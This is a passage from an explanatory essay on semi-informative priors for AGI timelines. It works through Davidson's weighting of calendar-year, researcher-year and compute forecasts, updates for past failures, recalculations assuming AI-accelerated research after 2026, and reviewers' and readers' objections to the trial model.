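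This result is sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold gain. The higher estimate would raise the returns to research to 2.1 and the strength of the loop to 1.2, above the threshold. However, they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to labour. With a weight of one third on labour, even if the fourfold gain is correct, it would add only 2.9% to research effort per ECI point, and the loop would stay below the threshold with either estimate of efficiency.

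As another check, their formula for effective AI researchers puts the gain in research effort from one ECI point at γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running agents. With γ at 0.3, the loop would become self-sustaining only if agents took about half of the research budget. With γ at 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. Neither calculation allows for the elasticity rising as models improve, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably happening. The latest few points could have a much larger effect than the average over all 16.

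Feedback can also stop early if AI helps with only part of the work. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one, total efficiency can at most double. Once that process uses almost no compute, improving it further achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also consider a case in which models get much better at coding and optimising algorithms but not at less clearly defined work. That acceleration would be real and would show up in an index like Anthropic's, but it might bring AGI little closer, because AGI must handle the other work too.

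Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold and argues that fast progress is weak evidence of having crossed it. In his model, a system crosses the threshold when each gain in capability raises research productivity by more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it. Extra chips or staff speed up progress without changing that balance, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may look like one that is only growing quickly. The time needed to build a new model also limits how fast gains feed back into research. If each gain leads to another 1.5 times as large six months later, its effects can't double faster than about once every ten months, however many agents a laboratory runs. Burtsev adds that companies copy from one another, so the field as a whole can cross the threshold when no single company has.

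METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. thezvi takes the report as support for the view that, on a simple extrapolation, full automation of AI research could be less than a year away. But METR isn't confident in its assessment, which changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The report is strongest as evidence against forecasts of little or no acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

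### A prior without a fixed growth rate

If AI systems do a growing share of the research, next year's research effort depends on how much they improve this year, so a forecaster can no longer extend a steady growth rate from the past. The forecaster then has to estimate the strength of this feedback, which is the kind of detail about how AI works that an outside view was supposed to avoid.

To see how much this matters, take the researcher-year forecast with 11% growth, rule out AGI through the end of 2025, and change only the pace of progress after that. Each unit of progress, measured by the index or something like it, keeps the same chance of producing AGI as it would have had at the old pace:

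| Pace from 2026 onwards | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Twice the old pace for two years, then half of it | 4.3% |
| The old pace | 5.5% |
| 1.4 times the old pace | 7.5% |
| Twice the old pace | 10% |
| Twice the old pace in 2026, then 20% faster every year | 25% |
| Twice the old pace in 2026, then doubling every year | 96% |

These are calculations with Davidson's formula, not published forecasts. The last row requires progress in 2036 to be about 2,000 times as fast as it was before 2026, which is hard to believe given the limits on chips and experiments. But the row above requires only a twelvefold speed-up, and its result still exceeds the 20% ceiling that applies when the growth rate never changes. This is because the acceleration adds trials after 2025 without adding any earlier failures.

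A count of calendar years would miss all of this, because 2026 is one year in every row. A count of training compute would miss it too, if METR is right that growth in training compute hasn't accelerated. Counting human researchers leaves out the agents, and total research compute stays the same when a company moves chips from experiments to agents. A forecaster who counted ECI points would be measuring progress rather than effort, and would have to assume that benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI.

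In every row of the table, the chance of AGI through the end of 2027 is between about 1% and 3%, so the strength of the feedback mainly affects forecasts for the 2030s.

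## Combining the units and updating on failure

A forecaster who is unsure whether to measure effort in calendar years, researcher-years or compute can give each unit a weight, equal to the probability that it is the right one, and average the three forecasts using those weights. Each unit also implied some chance that AGI would exist by now. Since it doesn't, the units that implied a higher chance should lose weight.

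This approach treats the units as rival hypotheses. Someone who thinks progress needs both researchers and compute would prefer a single unit that combines them. Davidson suggests using a 1% rise in a weighted geometric average of research labour and compute, but he leaves this to future work and mixes the separate units in his own forecast.

### Davidson's weights

Davidson notes that the researcher-year and compute forecasts involve more speculation, such as the exchange rate between research and compute, which is a reason to trust them less. But they also account for how much effort has gone into AI, which the calendar-year forecast does not. He finds these considerations about equally persuasive and gives each unit a third of the weight. Averaging 4%, 8% and 13% (his compute estimate after allowing for fewer virtual successes) gives about 8%.

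He admits that he set the weights by intuition. Reasonable changes to them can't move the result very far, since an average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. A bigger problem is that the researcher-year forecast and the exchange-rate version of the compute forecast both start from the calendar-year figure of 1/300, so spreading weight across the units doesn't protect against an error in that figure. If it should be 1/1000, the three forecasts fall to 1.5%, 3.3% and about 4.3%.

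His final calculation also sets aside some weight for AGI being impossible. Without it, the formula implies that AGI will eventually arrive as long as effort keeps growing. He works out three cases:

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 or later |
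| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Annual growth in researcher-years | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1.3%** | **7.5%** | **18%** |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5.3%** | **20%** | **35%** |

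He rounds these to 1%, 8% and 18% for 2036. He considers the low and high cases quite extreme, because each combines cautious or bold choices about several independent inputs. The failure to build AGI by 2020 has almost no effect on the low case, because its two units implied a 94% and a 90% chance of that failure. The 1% comes from assuming at the outset that AGI would be very hard.

The economist Robin Hanson, one of the report's academic reviewers, begins his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers that make their assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction with papers that scatter them, so that readers have to dig. The report's final calculation requires some digging. For instance, only a footnote and an appendix show that half of the central case's compute weight goes to the evolutionary marker. The same appendix lists 11% growth in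 researcher-years for the high case, where the table has 16%. Recalculating with 11% gives about 17%, so the report's calculation probably used 16%.

### Why the weights must change

Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, but then found that fixed weights lead to contradictory probabilities. In his example, one hypothesis says that each press of a red button has a 50% chance of making a sound, and the other says that the button never makes one. Alex gives each hypothesis half the weight and keeps those weights fixed, so he gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound. The chance of three silent presses is then 0.75³, or 42%. But Alex also believes there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of three silent presses must be at least 50%. To avoid the contradiction, Alex has to raise his weight on the silent hypothesis to two-thirds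 after the first silent press.

For AGI, the silent presses are the years, researcher-years or doublings of compute up to 2020. The chance that all of them would fail is the number of imaginary failures divided by the sum of imaginary and real failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and an exchange rate of X = 5, this gives:

| Unit | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight before | Weight after | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
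|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 299/363 = 82% | 33% | 40% | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years | 1,265/1,936 = 65% | 33% | 31% | 8.0% |
| Compute | 90.8/149.5 = 61% | 33% | 29% | 9.5% |

To find each new weight, multiply the old weight by the chance of no AGI, then divide by the total for all three units. The combined forecast is

0.40 × 4.2% + 0.31 × 8.0% + 0.29 × 9.5% ≈ 6.9%,

compared with 7.2% if the weights had stayed equal. The update is small because none of the units had made AGI by 2020 very likely.

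It is much larger for a rule that had. Davidson tests several rules by pairing each with the calendar-year forecast, at half the weight each, and assuming a $100 billion training run by 2036 where compute matters:

| Rule paired with calendar years | Its weight in 2020 | Forecast with fixed weights | Forecast with updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years, 11% growth | 44% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
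| Researcher-years, 21% growth | 38% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Compute, X = 5 | 43% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| Compute, X = 1 | 23% | 13% | 8.3% |
| Compute, lifetime marker | 38% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Compute, evolutionary marker | 55% | 13% | 14% |

With X at 1, the chance of no AGI by 2020 was only 24% under the compute rule, so that rule loses more than half its weight. The rule based on evolution gains weight because, with its late start date, the chance of no AGI by 2020 was 89%.

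This has a large effect on the central forecast. Recalculating from Davidson's inputs gives 7.4%, in line with the 7.5% and 7.3% that he reports in different places:

| Part of the central case | Initial weight | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 32.6% | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 25.9% | 8.0% |
| Compute, exchange rate | 5% | 4.0% | 8.8% |
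| Compute, lifetime marker | 10% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Compute, evolutionary marker | 15% | 17.6% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 13.2% | 0% |

The forecast depends heavily on the evolutionary marker, a hypothesis that Davidson doesn't literally believe. The marker has less than a fifth of the weight but contributes nearly two-fifths of the total. Moving its initial 15% weight to the exchange-rate method would lower the total to 5.9%.

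The possibility that AGI is impossible also limits how far a higher first-trial probability can raise the forecast. If a forecaster initially gives impossibility a weight of 20% and otherwise counts calendar years, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a forecast of 7.9%. Raising the first-trial probability to 1/10 lowers the forecast to 5.9%, because 64 failures are then so surprising that the weight on impossibility rises to 67%. Davidson thinks this update is far too large and treats it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

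The same method can combine different first-trial probabilities. If 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weights, the failures up to 2020 change those weights to about 7%, 36% and 56%. The calendar-year forecast for 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights stay fixed. Updating the weights on the units changes the forecast much less, which fits Davidson's view that the first-trial probability matters more than any other input.

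### Counting failures from 2000

Starting the count in 2000 excludes most of the failures that would shift weight between the units. The chance of no AGI by 2020 becomes 94% for calendar years and 86% for researcher-years, so the gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to 8. In Davidson's test with 21% growth in researcher-years, the later start raises the weight on researcher-years from 38% to 48% and the combined forecast from 6.8% to 9.7%.

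A start in 2000 helps compute less, because so much of the growth in compute came later. If training compute grew by 48% a year until 2010 and 4.3-fold a year from then on, it doubled about 27 times between 2000 and 2020. The exchange-rate method then gives a 77% chance of no AGI in that period, and the weights become 37%, 33% and 30%. With Davidson's late start for compute, 10^21 FLOP, the chance of no AGI is 92%, and each unit's weight stays close to a third.

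A late start therefore protects the most optimistic rules from evidence against them. This is how Davidson's high case reaches 18%. A late start is reasonable if earlier attempts had no prospect of success, but a forecaster needs a reason to believe this that doesn't depend on their failure. Otherwise, the forecaster could choose a later start date after every failure and never have to revise the forecast.

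### The forecast from the end of 2026

When Davidson rules out AGI through 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%.

The table below repeats the calculation for the ten years from 2027 to 2036, assuming no AGI by the end of 2026. It keeps the 1956 start date, 1 virtual success, the first-trial probability of 1/300 and an X of 5. Researcher-years grow by 11% a year throughout. Compute starts from the 58.7 doublings completed by 2020 and then grows fivefold a year. In one case this growth continues until 2036. In the other it slows after 2030 to 1.5-fold a year, roughly the rate that better chips alone would provide if spending stopped rising. The figures were calculated with Davidson's formula and are not published forecasts.

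| Unit | Calculation | Chance of AGI, 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 10/(299 + 70 + 10) | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years, measured in typical years | 25/(299 + 174 + 25) | 5.0% |
| Compute, fivefold growth throughout | 23.2/(90.8 + 72.6 + 23.2) | 12% |
| Compute, slower growth after 2030 | 12.8/(90.8 + 72.6 + 12.8) | 7.3% |

If the units had equal weights in 1956, their weights at the end of 2026 would be about 41%, 32% and 28%. The combined forecast is 6.1% if compute keeps growing fivefold and 4.7% if its growth slows.

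The slowdown abruptly lowers the yearly chance of AGI. With compute as the unit, AGI has a 1.3% chance of arriving in 2030, given that it hasn't arrived earlier. In 2031 the chance drops to 0.34%, not much higher than the calendar-year figure of 0.27%. Most of the drop comes from having fewer doublings each year, but the earlier boom also contributes, because each doubling that fails to produce AGI lowers the chance that the next one will. Had compute grown 1.5-fold a year ever since 2020, the chance in 2031 would be 0.38%.

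If the number of researchers stops growing after 2030, then by 2039 the yearly chance of AGI is lower when effort is measured in researcher-years than in calendar years. In 2051 it is 0.15% with researcher-years and 0.25% with calendar years.

The slowdown also explains why Davidson's forecast for 2100 is only 20%. He assumes that after 2036 the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year and spending on the largest training run stays constant. The average yearly chance of AGI in his central case falls from about 0.5% before 2036 to about 0.2% afterwards.

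None of these calculations use evidence about what AI systems can do. Davidson accepts that such a prior isn't useful when better evidence is available. For example, a forecaster doesn't need one to predict when an iPhone will be released if the company has already announced the date. The prior is also less useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. People disagree about whether this can be done for AGI, but a forecaster who thinks it can should give the figures above little weight.

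### Objections to a single probability

One academic reviewer objected to merging the forecasts into one number. A single probability doesn't distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin one knows nothing about, since both get 50%. Similarly, a merged forecast of 7% could come from three units that give similar forecasts or from three that give very different ones. The reviewer preferred to keep the separate forecasts, give each a weight, and choose actions by how much one might regret them.

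The difference can affect what people do. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. Of five equally weighted forecasts, four are certain that AGI is far away and one is certain that it is near. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, so someone who maximises expected value won't invest. But if AGI is near, not investing is worth 2 less than investing, and if AGI is far away, investing is worth only 1 less than not investing. Someone who wants to minimise their worst regret will therefore invest. The reply to the review conceded that averaging suits people who maximise expected value and may not suit others.

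The same reviewer doubted that the model included everything relevant. A government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from building AGI first. Events like these would change the chance of success per trial, and adding more units to the mixture doesn't account for them.

### Objections to the idea of trials

In an online discussion of Epoch AI's explainer, one reader called repeated trials with a constant chance of success worthless as a model of invention. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even if thousands of them had worked on one for centuries. By the early nineteenth century, people were making expensive, short-lived electric lights, and a few decades later a practical bulb was almost inevitable. On this view, the chance of success is close to zero until the prerequisites exist and then rises steeply.

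Another reader replied that Thomas Edison found a good filament by trying thousands of materials, any of which might have worked. The critic answered that Edison's search took up only a small part of the period in which people tried to make electric lights. Both can be right, because a model with a constant chance of success per trial may fit the search once the prerequisites exist but fits the decades before it badly.

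Davidson agrees that AI research isn't literally a series of such trials and gives three answers, which he develops in his reply to two other reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. His first answer is that a forecaster can start the count later, when success had become possible. His second is that a forecaster can use a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, like the ten-step model but without a fixed order. If the chance of success in the first century stays the same, requiring two achievements raises the calendar-year forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The forecast rises because these models move probability from the earliest years to later ones.

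His third answer, in Appendix 12, does without trials altogether. The forecaster can simply state how likely AGI is to require each possible amount of effort. With 1 virtual success, the probability that AGI first arrives in the nth unit of effort is approximately

β/(β+n)²,

where β is the number of imaginary failures, or 299 for calendar years. This curve starts at about 1/300 and falls to a quarter of that height after 299 years. Someone who finds the curve reasonable can use it without believing that each year resembles a coin toss.

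The question is then whether another reasonable curve would give a very different forecast. Davidson expects the difference to be less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster keeps the same views about how hard AGI looked in 1956, how much to learn from failure, and how fast the inputs will grow. As a partial test, he compares his curve with two that fall more slowly:

| First-trial probability | His curve | Constant chance each year, with no learning from failure | Flat curve |
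|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15% | 16% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.59% | 1.60% |

He says the argument isn't conclusive and lists more than ten other families of curves that he hasn't examined. The table covers only calendar years, where past failures matter less than for the faster-growing units.

The only curves Davidson can think of that would change the forecast by more than a factor of two are those that make AGI especially likely or unlikely between 2020 and 2036. He considers such curves unreasonable for someone who has been in isolation since 1956. The critic's account of the light bulb implies a curve of this kind, with a steep rise once the prerequisites are in place, but gives no date for the rise. A forecaster needs evidence about the technology itself to judge whether the rise will come before or after 2036.
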